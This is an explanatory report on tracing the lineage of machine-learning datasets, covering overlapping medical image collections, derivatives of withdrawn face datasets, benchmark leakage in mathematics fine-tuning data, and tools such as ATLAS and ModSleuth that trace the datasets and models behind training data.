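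A *Frankenstein dataset* is assembled from other datasets and redistributed under a new name. The maker of one such dataset merged several collections without noticing that one of them already contained another. If a team then splits the merged dataset at random, copies of the same image can end up in both parts. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes the general problem.

Worse, one team reported an external validation, meaning a test on data from a different source, but the test dataset contained both of the team's training datasets. Only 13 of the 61 papers had attempted an external validation.

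Sometimes only a dataset's name changes. Sixteen of the papers used a set of children's chest X-rays published by Kermany and colleagues as their comparison group. Paul Mooney had uploaded it to Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and many papers call it the Mooney dataset. *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021) uses a third name, the "Kaggle Dataset", for the same 5,856 images. If one paper cites Kermany and another cites Mooney, their models may therefore have learned from the same X-rays.

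The children were between one and five years old, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model could score well by telling children from adults, and a second model trained on the same images under the other name could do the same. Both might fail on an adult without COVID-19. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a classifier could tell which dataset an X-ray came from even with the lungs removed from the image. If each diagnosis comes from a different dataset, a model can predict the diagnosis by recognizing the dataset.

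Models trained on scans from two different hospitals could still share an ancestor dataset. Most models in the review that worked on single CT slices started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, and a team that traces only the medical images would miss that connection.

### Re-uploaded medical images

Mooney's upload was one of many. In *Copycats* (2024), Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues searched sharing platforms for copies of medical datasets, with the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) as their main example. In May 2024 they found 640 related datasets on Kaggle and 27 on Hugging Face. The originals take up 38 gigabytes and the Kaggle versions 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much. Some uploaders had cropped the pictures or added outlines of the lesions, which changes the file sizes, so this ratio isn't a count of full copies.

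Several of the popular versions, with around 13,000 downloads, omitted their source or licence. Titles were also unreliable. One copy of PAD-UFES-20, another skin dataset, contained ISIC images, and a dataset called "ACDC lung" contained heart scans. ACDC is a heart-scan challenge, and a separate lung challenge has a similar name. The original releases of only six out of ten popular medical datasets clearly recorded which patient each image came from. Uploaders often keep only the images and diagnoses, so a copy may lack this information even when the original has it.

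It can also be hard to tell an external test from an internal one in skin datasets. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes a model trained on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images, and uses 1,511 images from ISIC 2018 as an external test. *M-IDoL* (2026) lists the same 10,015 training images and a test set of 1,512, both under the name HAM10000. The two test sets are very probably the same images, because HAM10000 was the training set for the 2018 ISIC challenge. The training and test sets may have no images in common, but their different names aren't evidence that they came from separate sources.

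The yearly ISIC datasets overlap too. *M-IDoL*'s figures for 2017 add up to 2,750 images, while *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), which merged 29 skin datasets and removed duplicates, counts only 1,696 for that year. Both list 1,279 for 2016, so about a thousand of the 2017 images were probably already in the 2016 set. A single dataset can also contain many duplicates. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) removed those that an earlier audit had found in Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of skin conditions, and kept 11,394 of its 16,577 images.

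In the largest recent audit, Kirchhoff and colleagues gathered 1,034 public datasets of three-dimensional radiology scans. They treated the 782 from one archive, OpenNeuro, as a single dataset, which left 253 to compare. Of these, 136 overlapped with at least one other, and chains of overlaps connected 107 of them into a single group.

Removing duplicates reduced the number of scans by only 7.2 per cent, but a small reduction across the whole collection doesn't rule out a large overlap between two particular datasets. The LiTS liver scans, for example, are also available as part of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K each include LiTS, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K. A team that trained one model on CT-ORG and a second model to check it on AbdomenCT-1K would have trained both partly on the same liver scans.

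The researchers have put about 526,000 of their hashes online, so a team can compare its scans with public ones without uploading patients' images, although the comparison will miss many copies.

### Derivatives of withdrawn datasets

When publishers withdraw a dataset, the datasets derived from it usually stay in circulation. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, a 2021 Princeton University study by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, examined 946 papers that cited three face and person recognition datasets or their derivatives. Two of the three, DukeMTMC (video of people on Duke University's campus) and MS-Celeb-1M (celebrity photographs gathered by Microsoft), went offline in April 2019 after criticism of how their makers had collected the images and how others were using them. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was never withdrawn, but in 2019 its makers added a disclaimer against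 using it to show that a system was ready for commercial use.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Available, with a disclaimer |
| Derived datasets found | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 2 | 5 | Not applicable |
| Repositories offering models trained on it | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20% sample | 73 | 54 | Not applicable |

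If the sample is representative, researchers used the two withdrawn datasets or their derivatives more than 600 times in papers from 2020. While the study was still in progress, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* that at least 135 papers had used DukeMTMC data after its removal, which they dated to June 2019. Most of the use in 2020 was through derivatives. For example, researchers have used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures of people cropped from the original video, much more than the video itself.

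The Princeton group analysed 41 derivatives, the 35 datasets plus six types of pretrained model. They know of no systematic way to find derivatives and came across others that weren't on their list, so 41 is a minimum. Papers were often vague about which version they had used, and in 42 of 446 cases the researchers couldn't work out which dataset a citation referred to.

Withdrawing a dataset also makes its lineage harder to trace. The official MS-Celeb-1M site now has only filler text, and DukeMTMC's no longer loads. Five of the MS-Celeb-1M derivatives were made by removing wrong or unusable pictures from the original. Two face recognition models trained on different derivatives from this group could have learned to recognize the same celebrities from the same photographs, even though each paper cites a different dataset. Anyone tracing the lineage should compare the two derivatives directly,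 since the original may be unavailable.

Tiny Images has also been withdrawn, over offensive labels and the lack of consent from people in the pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still descend from it, as do Barz and Denzler's corrected test sets, whose replacement pictures also came from Tiny Images.

### Two diagnostic models with the same patients

Suppose a hospital uses one model to identify the type of brain tumour in an MRI image and a second model to check the answer. The first model's paper cites a dataset of 3,064 images from 233 patients, hosted on the repository Figshare. The second model's paper cites a newer public collection with a training folder and a test folder. Both datasets are real, and *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) includes an audit of the newer one.

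The auditors matched 305 of its 1,600 test images to Figshare. These came from 146 patients, of whom 141 also had images in the training folder. If the first model learned from the whole Figshare dataset and the second from the training folder, at least 141 of the first model's 233 patients, or 61 per cent, are also in the second model's training data. The true figure is probably higher, because this count omits patients whose images are only in the training folder.

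A tracer who starts with only the two papers could look for the overlap in four steps:

1. Compare the dataset names. They are different, and nothing suggests a connection.
2. Compare file hashes. This would probably find nothing either, since Figshare distributes the scans as MATLAB data files and merged collections generally use ordinary image formats.
3. Compare perceptual hashes, then check the pixels of each candidate pair. The check is essential. When the auditors grouped images by hash alone, chains of similar-looking scans joined 1,500 training images into a single group. With the pixel check, the largest group had 64.
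4. Look up the patient code of every Figshare image that has a match, then find all the other images from that patient.

In the audit, the fourth step, the patient check, found that 296 of the 305 Figshare test images came from patients who were also in the training folder. The search for near-duplicates had flagged 569 test images from all sources, and the patient check raised the total to 827. The 258 added images had no verified near-duplicate in the training folder, so image matching alone would have missed 87 per cent of the 296 Figshare images.

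An MRI scan consists of many slices, and two slices through the same tumour can look quite different. The Figshare dataset has about 13 images per patient. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) reports an audit of 3,064 brain images, probably this same dataset, that found no two with identical content. If developers removed every matching image from one training set and then claimed that their two models had separate sources, both models would still have learned from many of the same tumours.

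They would also have learned from the same diagnoses. If a doctor recorded the wrong tumour type for one of these patients, every slice from that patient could carry the mistake into both datasets.

Many of the newer collection's other tumour images matched none of the sources the auditors checked. Without patient codes, the developers can't tell whether those images also show the same patients, so they should assign the images to the "unknown" root.

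## Tracing merged fine-tuning collections

Once someone has merged a mathematics problem into a larger collection, it usually has nothing to identify its origin. Researchers can try to trace it by reading what each dataset's makers wrote about their sources, or by looking for the same examples in older datasets. Research groups have automated much of both methods, mainly for collections of mathematics and programming problems. Several datasets appear in both kinds of study, so researchers can check one method against the other.

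### Tracing through documents

Li and colleagues gave the reading to a group of language-model agents. Their system keeps a queue of datasets and does the following for each one:

1. Check that the dataset exists on Hugging Face and that the system hasn't already processed it. Set its release date to the date of the upload or of the paper, whichever is earlier.
2. Search the dataset card for links to papers, blog posts and code repositories. Fetch these documents and strip out clutter such as web formatting and blocks of code.
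3. Have several agents read the documents and write a record for each source. The record contains the source's name, how the makers used it, how confident the agent is, and the passage that supports the link. The agents ignore datasets that the makers mention only as a test or a rival.
4. Merge the records and match informal names to exact Hugging Face names. Discard any link whose source is newer than the dataset supposedly made from it, and send doubtful links to a person.
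5. Add the remaining sources to the queue and repeat. Stop at datasets that have no recorded sources or that date from before 2020.

Keeping the supporting passage lets a person check a link without rereading the whole paper. Removing code is risky because a script is sometimes the only place the makers list all their sources.

The date check can also remove true links if a date is wrong. The published results date FineWeb to September 2021, more than two years before its makers described it, perhaps because an agent found the wrong paper. With that date, the system would reject any real source of FineWeb that came out in 2022 or 2023.

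Starting from 83 widely used datasets, the system produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. In the table, depth is the number of steps back through a dataset's ancestors:

| Field | Datasets | Average depth | No recorded sources | Most reused ancestors (direct descendants) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% | MATH (19), GSM8K (14), NuminaMath-CoT (13) |
| Programming | 98 | 2.12 | 44% | TACO (11), APPS (10), CodeContests (9) |
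| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% | FLAN (7), Alpaca (6), a copy of ShareGPT (5) |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% | Five datasets (3 each) |

Some datasets belong to several fields, so the second column adds up to more than 430. MATH consists of competition problems, and GSM8K consists of school word problems. NuminaMath-CoT is partly derived from both, so a dataset that took material from all three may have taken some of it twice.

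Mathematics datasets have long lineages because people keep rewriting and re-solving the same problems. General-purpose datasets more often gather material from many places, although a few very large collections strongly affect the figures. FineWeb, xP3, Aya and P3 account for 314 of the 971 links. FineWeb alone has 111 direct sources, probably because the agents counted each Common Crawl snapshot as a dataset. If so, the snapshots make up more than a third of the general-purpose datasets, and FineWeb accounts for much of their low average depth.

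Average depths also differ greatly between versions of the tool. *OpenDataArena*, which describes the first version, reports averages of 5.18 for mathematics datasets and 4.83 for general ones. The first version's graph was nearly the same size, with 411 datasets and 941 links from 70 starting points, so the lineages are very unlikely to have shrunk this much. The first version's averages may cover only the starting datasets, while the newer ones also include ancestors with a depth of zero. The newer paper also leaves a dataset out of its ranking of the deepest ones. OmniThought is first, at nine steps, but OmniThought-0528, which the paper traces back to OmniThought, should be at least ten steps deep.

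The older graph provides better evidence on whether datasets for different subjects have separate sources. A search from 30 mathematics datasets reached 378 of the graph's 411 datasets, and a search from 10 science datasets reached 331, so at least 298 were in both results. A typical mathematics dataset and a typical science dataset may overlap less than this, because some starting datasets were on more than one field's list and a single large collection such as AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled can bring in most of the graph. Still, a difference in subject is clearly weak support for a claim of separate sources. In the newer graph, only 16 per cent of the links into science datasets come from other science datasets, while 23 per cent come from mathematics and 26 per cent from programming.

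Li and colleagues also found that the number of new general-purpose datasets without ancestors fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, which they take as a sign of saturation. The fall is probably exaggerated, because a dataset that isn't one of the starting datasets enters the graph only after someone has built on it, and few people had had time to build on the newest ones.

### Examples that arrive by two routes

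Fast-Math-R1-SFT is a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Its makers combined OpenR1-Math-220k with Light-R1-SFTData, apparently without noticing that the second already included material from the first. Li and colleagues call Light-R1-SFTData a superset of OpenR1-Math-220k. They hashed each example's instruction, input and answer together and found a redundancy rate of 5.30 per cent in Fast-Math-R1-SFT.

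A figure of 5.30 per cent is surprisingly low for a combination of a dataset and its superset. The makers may have selected only some examples from each, or the "superset" may contain only part of the smaller dataset. The test also misses repeated problems whose worked solutions differ, because their hashes don't match, so the share of repeated problems could be much higher.

Of the 83 starting datasets, 17 had redundancy rates above 1 per cent. Open-instruct-v1 had the highest rate, at 46.48 per cent. It descends by two routes from Self-Instruct's 175 seeds, but that can explain very little of its redundancy. Opc-sft-stage2 (27.96 per cent), codeforces-cots (23.12 per cent) and Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT (19.89 per cent) had the next highest rates.

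The last of these makes it hard to read the rates as evidence of overlapping ancestors, because Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT has no ancestors in the graph. Its repeated examples must come from a source the agents missed or from repetition within the dataset.

Someone who has the parents' files can separate the two causes. Suppose a merged dataset has $N$ examples, of which $n_i$ came from parent $i$. If $d_i$ of those are distinct, and the merged dataset has $D$ distinct examples overall, then

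$$\frac{N-D}{N}=\frac{\sum_i (n_i-d_i)}{N}+\frac{\sum_i d_i-D}{N}$$

The first term on the right is repetition within the parents, and the second is repetition between them. For example, a collection might take 60,000 examples from one parent, 45,000 of them distinct, and 40,000 from another, 35,000 of them distinct. If 70,000 distinct examples remain after merging, the redundancy rate is 30 per cent, with 20 percentage points from repetition within the parents and 10 from overlap between them. Only the overlap is evidence that the parents have a common source.

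### Benchmark questions passed down a lineage

The makers of Caco-1.3M didn't take data directly from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems. Their dataset nevertheless contains 1,672 of its 4,406 questions, or 37.95 per cent, because two of its parents had included the benchmark. Li and colleagues found this by following the lineage graph to likely sources of leakage and then searching the files for exact copies. They did the same for other datasets and benchmarks:

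| Benchmark (questions) | Found in the parent | Found in the child |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (4,406) | DeepScaleR: 3,502; Big-Math: 2,554 | Caco-1.3M: 1,672 |
| Omni-MATH | Big-Math: 2,554 | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled: 1,275 |
| Omni-MATH | Skywork-OR1: 4,265 | SYNTHETIC-2: 1,014 |
| Omni-MATH | Light-R1-SFTData: 122 | Fast-Math-R1-SFT: 214 |
| TheoremQA (799) | MathInstruct: 535 | OpenThoughts2-1M: 71 |
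| LiveCodeBench v5 (101) | DeepCoder: 89 | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled: 45 |

Caco's two parents together contain at least 3,502 and possibly all 4,406 of the Omni-MATH questions, so Caco inherited between 38 and 48 per cent of the leaked questions. OpenHermes-2.5 contains nearly nine in ten of the TheoremQA questions in Open-Platypus, whereas OpenThoughts2-1M has only 71 of the 535 in MathInstruct. A team therefore can't use a link in the graph to predict how much leakage to expect.

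Fast-Math-R1-SFT has 214 Omni-MATH questions, more than Light-R1-SFTData, the parent they supposedly came from. Both routes in the graph from Omni-MATH to Fast-Math-R1-SFT pass through Light-R1-SFTData, but at least 92 of the 214 questions have no exact match there, a discrepancy the documents didn't reveal. Either the graph lacks a route, perhaps through OpenR1-Math-220k, or the copies in Light-R1-SFTData have slightly different wording or formatting.

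The paper identifies leakage in 15 different datasets but gives the number as 19 because it counts a dataset once for each benchmark whose questions it contains. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled contains questions from three benchmarks, and Open-Platypus and OpenHermes-2.5 each contain questions from two. UltraFeedback, also among the 15, contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

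### Tracing through contents

In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the examples instead. They studied datasets for *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a type of training in which a program rewards a model if its final answer to a problem is correct. These datasets suit content matching because they consist mostly of mathematics questions with short answers. Their method, ATLAS, tries to trace each question to its *atomic source*, the place where someone first collected or wrote it, such as a book, website or competition.

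The procedure alternates between automatic matching and human detective work:

1. Gather the datasets and their known sources. Read 30 to 50 examples from each to learn its format, then reduce every example to the bare question and answer.
2. Go through the datasets from oldest to newest and hash each question. When a hash appears for the first time, start a record for it. When it appears again, add the dataset, date, answer and any source label to that record.
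3. For questions without a known source, use embeddings to find the most similar questions in the pool. Have a person check each proposed match.
4. If more than 1 per cent of the questions are still unmatched, study their style for clues to a missing source. Add likely datasets to the pool and start again, dropping any that produce no useful matches.

In step 3, a neural network called Sentence-BERT computes the embeddings, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar ones. The usual measure of how close two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are is their cosine similarity:

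$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. One pair in the paper, which scores 0.98, is the same problem about Archimedes and Brahmagupta playing a game, with different line breaks and mathematical markup. An exact hash would miss this match, but MinHash would probably find it because nearly all the words are the same.

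Embeddings are more useful when the wording has changed. In a training question from Big-Math, a player called Sir Alex puts powers of two into nine cells until only $2^n$ remains, and the model must find the maximum number of moves in terms of $n$. A benchmark question called for the same calculation with $2^{40}$ and added an irrelevant genie. The pair's similarity is 0.90. The training answer is a formula,

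$$2\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{n}{i}-1$$

and setting $n=40$ gives 200,293,447, exactly the benchmark's answer. A model that had learned the formula would only need to substitute a number.

High similarity can also be misleading. Two unrelated exam questions about trains may differ only in their speeds and distances and get almost the same embedding. The procedure therefore has a person check the matches, so the method still takes a lot of work.

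### The 99.7 per cent figure

ATLAS produced records for 1,450,827 questions. Huang and colleagues report that they attributed over 99.7 per cent of them to 20 atomic sources, but their detailed counts give a slightly lower figure:

| Group | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 atomic sources | 1,440,660 | 99.3% |
| Questions from four benchmarks | 6,093 | 0.4% |
| No match | 4,074 | 0.3% |
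| **Total** | **1,450,827** | **100%** |

The published percentage is correct only if the benchmarks count as sources too. More importantly, it measures how many questions were matched to a source, not how many were matched correctly. The procedure repeats until no more than 1 per cent of the questions are unmatched, so any completed run matches at least 99 per cent, and a question matched to the wrong source counts as a success. Measuring accuracy would require hiding the labels of questions with known origins and checking how often ATLAS recovers them.

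The counts still show how concentrated these datasets are. Two sources, a set of Chinese school exercises and a set of olympiad problems, supply 44 per cent of the questions. The 13 RLVR datasets and five older collections in the study together have about 3.7 million rows, or roughly 2.5 for each distinct question. Some of the extra rows could be ones the team discarded, but most are probably reused questions.

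The researchers also compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked examples with a similarity of at least 0.90. This figure counts training examples, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above for Caco and the other datasets, which are shares of a benchmark. It is probably an underestimate, because the researchers saw many more leaked questions at similarities around 0.80, especially where someone had turned a multiple-choice question into an open one.

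A training dataset can match a benchmark without anyone having copied from the benchmark. One question in DeepMath-103K, about 1,997 real numbers, closely matches a question in BeyondAIME and has the same answer. DeepMath-103K came out months earlier, so both probably took the question from an older source, perhaps a 1997 competition. Training on DeepMath-103K still exposes a model to the test question, so the effect on test scores is the same as if the question had been copied from BeyondAIME. For lineage, the match suggests that the two datasets share an ancestor and that neither descends from the other.

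Removing the leaked questions didn't lower test scores. Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of model on DeepScaleR and on DAPO-Math-17k, with and without the leaked questions. In all four comparisons, the cleaned data gave a higher average over seven mathematics benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Each training run used 64,000 questions in total, so each question in DeepScaleR would have appeared only once or twice, and the training rewarded correct answers without showing them to the model. Leakage could matter more in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce the answer.

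### Blind spots of the two methods

Li and colleagues acknowledge that tracing through documents fails when a dataset's makers don't name their sources. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many links their system misses. In the NEXUS test, a similar agent missed up to 19 per cent of the documented sources, and hidden reuse would add to the number missed.

Judging by their names, at least three of the 31 datasets that they describe as independent original sources probably derive from other datasets. Besides GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, the list includes openr1_hard, which looks like the difficult part of an OpenR1 dataset, and nemotron_science_lf_filtered, which looks like a filtered version of Nemotron's science data. This is a rough check, since other datasets on the list may also be derived without having names that show it.

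Content matching works even if a dataset's makers are dishonest about its sources, but it can fail when the text has been reworded. Several rounds of rewriting in the style of Evol-Instruct could leave no recognizable match, and so could translation if the embedding network handles only one language well. Documentation can still connect such datasets, because a statement such as "we rewrote Alpaca's instructions" remains true however much the text has changed.

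Some rewriting makes tracing easier, though. Eurus-2-RL-Data includes multiple-choice questions from NuminaMath-CoT rewritten as open-ended ones, and many later datasets inherited the new versions. Finding several of these versions in a dataset suggests that they came from Eurus-2-RL-Data or one of its descendants rather than directly from NuminaMath-CoT.

Content matching also depends on which datasets are in the pool. ATLAS processes the datasets in date order, so if the true source is missing, it can attribute an example to the earliest copy in the pool. For example, a question about polynomials in DAPO-Math-17k is labeled as coming from AReaL-boba, a collection from 2025. Almost the same question, with the same answer, is in OlympiadBench, a benchmark from 2024, so the question can't have originated in AReaL-boba. It isn't clear that DAPO got the question from AReaL-boba either, because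 the paper's chronological list puts DAPO before AReaL-boba. The label may have come from a source tag that someone added later.

| Situation | Documents | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The makers don't name a source | No link | A match, if the wording survives |
| Someone has rewritten every question | A link, if the makers mention it | Probably no match |
| The original dataset is private or deleted | Possibly still a name | Credit may go to a later copy |
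| Two teams copied the same website | A link only if both name the site | A match, but perhaps the wrong direction |
| A team needs to know how much was reused | Seldom recorded | A count of matches |

Getting a dataset's origin wrong matters less for some claims of separate training data than for others. If both models trained on the same question, their data overlaps, whichever website the question came from. But a team that wants to replace one dataset with an independent one needs to know the correct origin, or it may choose another copy of the same material.

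### Running both methods on DeepMath-103K

DeepMath-103K shows how the two methods can correct each other. In the graph from Li and colleagues, it descends from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions from the web. WebInstructSub descends from OpenHermes-2.5, and so from Open-Platypus, Alpaca and the rest of that family. DeepMath-103K has a depth of eight, one of the highest in the graph, but the graph doesn't show how much of it came from each ancestor.

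ATLAS assigns 97,025 questions to a source labelled "deepmath_stack_exchange". If they are all in DeepMath-103K, as the label implies, they make up about 94 per cent of it. Huang and colleagues note that later RLVR datasets have seldom used these questions, and took replacements from them when removing leaked questions from DAPO-Math-17k.

Together, the results suggest that the questions came from the Stack Exchange forums and reached DeepMath-103K largely through WebInstructSub. If so, they are new to RLVR datasets but not to training data in general. ATLAS couldn't have detected this because WebInstructSub wasn't in its pool. Adding WebInstructSub and rerunning the match would test this explanation directly.

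Comparing contents would also test the graph's doubtful link from OpenHermes-2.5 to WebInstructSub. MAmmoTH2, which released WebInstructSub, trained models on OpenHermes-2.5 as well, so an agent could easily mistake a dataset used alongside WebInstructSub for one used to make it. OpenHermes-2.5 contains 498 TheoremQA questions, yet the leakage counts have no entry for WebInstructSub or DeepMath-103K. That is only weak evidence against the link, because MAmmoTH2 removed TheoremQA questions before training and DeepMath-103K is advertised as free of benchmark questions. Searching WebInstructSub for a few thousand ordinary OpenHermes-2.5 examples would be a better test.

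If the link is false, a branch of ancestors should be removed from DeepMath-103K's lineage. Missing links make datasets look more separate than they are, but a single false link can make a dataset appear related to dozens of others.

Suppose a team trains one model on DeepMath-103K and a second model, which checks the first, on WebInstruct-CFT. The second dataset isn't in the ATLAS pool, so content matching as published wouldn't connect them. The lineage graph does connect them, because both descend from WebInstructSub, but it doesn't show how many questions they share. The team could find that number by running an embedding search between the two files.

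### What "atomic source" leaves undecided

Huang and colleagues call a source atomic if it has a single origin or if its data follow a consistent standard. The second condition lets them stop tracing well before they reach a root source. Five of their 20 atomic sources are synthetic or partly synthetic, and these five supply 31 per cent of all the questions. They include Orca-Math and a source labelled "meta_math", presumably MetaMathQA. MetaMathQA consists of problems expanded from GSM8K and MATH, while Orca-Math started from a wider range of word-problem collections, including GSM8K.

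This choice affects the root shares. Under the published labels, GSM8K and MATH together supply only 1.7 per cent of the questions. Counting MetaMathQA as their descendant would raise this to 2.5 per cent. A tracer would also have to divide Orca-Math's 8.6 per cent between GSM8K and the other collections its makers used. Two other sources, "synthetic_math" and "synthetic_amc", supply another 16 per cent and, judging by their names, also look like expansions of older problems. A complete lineage would also include the models that wrote the new versions, since they could have introduced the same errors into several datasets.

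Other sources count as atomic only because the tracing stopped there. "Dapo" and "areal_boba", which account for 20,132 questions, have the same names as two of the RLVR datasets whose origins the study set out to find. Adding these questions to the 4,074 with no match would bring the unresolved share to 1.7 per cent, which is above the study's threshold for continuing the search.

The labels can also make datasets look more closely related than they are. The school exercises count as one atomic source of 342,217 questions, although many teachers and examiners presumably wrote them. Two datasets could draw entirely different exercises from this source and still have a shared-root mass of 1. Conversely, the same competition problem may appear on a forum, in an olympiad collection and in MATH, which each have their own label. Its label may then depend on which copy entered the pool first.

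A team that uses these labels should therefore calculate the shared-root mass twice, first with the labels as published and then with each synthetic source traced back to the problems it expanded. If one model learned from GSM8K and its checker from MetaMathQA, the first calculation would give 0, while the second could be much higher, depending on how much of MetaMathQA came from GSM8K.

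## Tracing the models that write, filter and grade training data

Nemotron-PrismMath is a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. SmolTalk, a fine-tuning dataset, includes summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The problems and the summaries have no record overlap and different root sources. But Adhikesaven and colleagues traced the models behind several recent language models and found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct helped produce both. A graph with arrows only between datasets would not show this connection.

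Two datasets can depend on the same model even if it wrote none of their text. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and FineWeb-Edu were both filtered by classifiers trained on Llama-3-70B-Instruct's ratings of educational value. If a team trains one model on algebra pages from FineMath and its checker on history pages from FineWeb-Edu, the two models share no pages, but Llama's ratings influenced the selection of both sets.

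### How ModSleuth finds the models

ModSleuth, the tool that Adhikesaven and colleagues built, starts from a released model and traces the models and datasets that went into making it. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Like the system that Li and colleagues built for datasets, it works through public documentation, records a supporting passage for each link and repeats the search for every new item. It reads training code as well as papers and cards. ModSleuth first lists every mention of a model or dataset exactly as written, then works out which item each mention refers to. It then records the links, each with a description of what the older item contributed. It rejects links without evidence and flags contradictions for review.

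A *direct* dependency is anything that affected the model's training or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This includes models that wrote, filtered or graded its training data and models that extracted text from scanned pages. The definition is recursive, so the data used to train those models count too, even if their influence is remote or weak. For example, a dataset used to train a text-extraction model to read equations is a direct dependency, just like the text the language model learned from. An *indirect* dependency only informed the developers' decisions, such as a model they used for testing or a recipe they adopted from someone else. Ordinary citations and comparisons with rival models count as neither.

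Model names can be ambiguous, as dataset names can. A paper may mention "Olmo 3 32B" when several releases fit that name. ModSleuth organises names in an *identity lattice*, with a general point for each model family, narrower points for a size or training stage, and a final point for each exact release. A link goes to the narrowest point that the evidence supports. If one dataset's makers credit "Qwen3" and another's credit Qwen3-32B, the lattice records that the two are related, but not that they are the same model. Anyone assessing a claim that two models learned from separate sources should also leave that question open.

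The evidence is often in places a casual reader wouldn't check. For 23.5 per cent of the links in the finished graph, the only evidence was in training code or scripts. Someone who read only the cards on Hugging Face could have found at most about 40 per cent of the links.

### What the counts cover

Adhikesaven and colleagues traced four releases with unusually good documentation. They were Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2; NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super; DR Tulu, an Ai2 model for researching questions in depth; and SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face. The totals depend on the scope:

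| Scope | Links | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Links straight into one of the four models | 484 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main comparison: links found while investigating a model and leading to it | 1,060 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| All links leading to any of the four, whichever investigation found them | 1,654 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Whole graph, including sibling and earlier models | 9,112 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

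The main comparison is between ModSleuth and general-purpose assistants given the same task. The best assistant, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314 verified links. ModSleuth found more, but about 94 per cent of its lead came from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Super. On DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46 links and ModSleuth found 44. ModSleuth records a separate link for each job a model did, so its higher total may be partly due to dividing links more finely.

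"Verified" means that Claude read the cited evidence, searched for more, and agreed. Claude also did the original search, and the researchers acknowledge that the same bias could affect both stages. Of the 9,112 links in the whole graph, 7,458 don't lead to any of the four models, and the remaining 1,654 are all counted as verified. Either the graph already excludes rejected links, or the checker accepted every link that leads to the four models.

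The share of links that the tracing found is unknown. The researchers tried to build a complete graph by hand for comparison, but after many hours they hadn't completed one for even a single model. Undocumented links are also missing, so the totals are best read as minimums, although errors the checker missed could have inflated them.

The wider scope of 1,654 links has a breakdown by role:

| What the ancestor contributed | Type | Links |
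|---|---|---|
| Training data | Direct | 813 |
| An operation on training data, such as writing, filtering or rewriting | Direct | 350 |
| Weights | Direct | 28 |
| Tests and trial runs that informed decisions | Indirect | 360 |
| Methods | Indirect | 103 |

At least 319 of the 350 operations involve a model. The others involve datasets, such as a benchmark whose questions the developers removed. In these four releases, models contributed by processing or producing data at least eleven times as often as by passing on their weights.

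A family tree based on weights would miss nearly all the influence of models that write, filter and grade training data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking models when one was made by fine-tuning, compressing, adapting or merging another. Two models trained on text from the same generator could be in separate trees.

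The longest chains have eight steps and lead to two versions of Olmo 3, Instruct and Think. Nemotron 3 Super's longest has five steps, SmolLM3's three and DR Tulu's two. A short chain may mean that the training was simple or that the documentation is incomplete.

### From Llama to SmolLM3, and from Claude to DR Tulu

Tracing SmolLM3 back to Llama requires three cards:

1. SmolLM3's card lists FineMath as pretraining data and doesn't mention Llama.
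2. FineMath's card describes a classifier that selected the pages.
3. The classifier's card names Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the model whose ratings it learned from.

The chain is Llama → ratings → classifier → FineMath → SmolLM3. It has four steps if the ratings count as a dataset, but the graph's maximum of three for SmolLM3 suggests that they don't. The classifier only imitates Llama's ratings, and neither it nor Llama wrote the pages. If Llama tended to underrate terse proofs, for example, FineMath would probably have too few of them, and SmolLM3 would have had less chance to learn from them.

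Olmo 3 was also trained on FineMath, so Llama's ratings affected which web pages it learned from, even though Ai2 had taken some care to avoid Llama. When its developers used a post-training dataset derived partly from Llama, they kept only the reasoning examples that didn't involve Llama models. They also rebuilt a Llama-based method for rewriting mathematics data, using Qwen3 instead.

The second chain ends at DR Tulu, whose paper states that OpenAI models generated its training data. The appendix also mentions examples from ScholarQA, an Ai2 system that answers questions using scientific papers. ScholarQA's code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so the chain is Claude Sonnet 3.7 → ScholarQA → DR Tulu.

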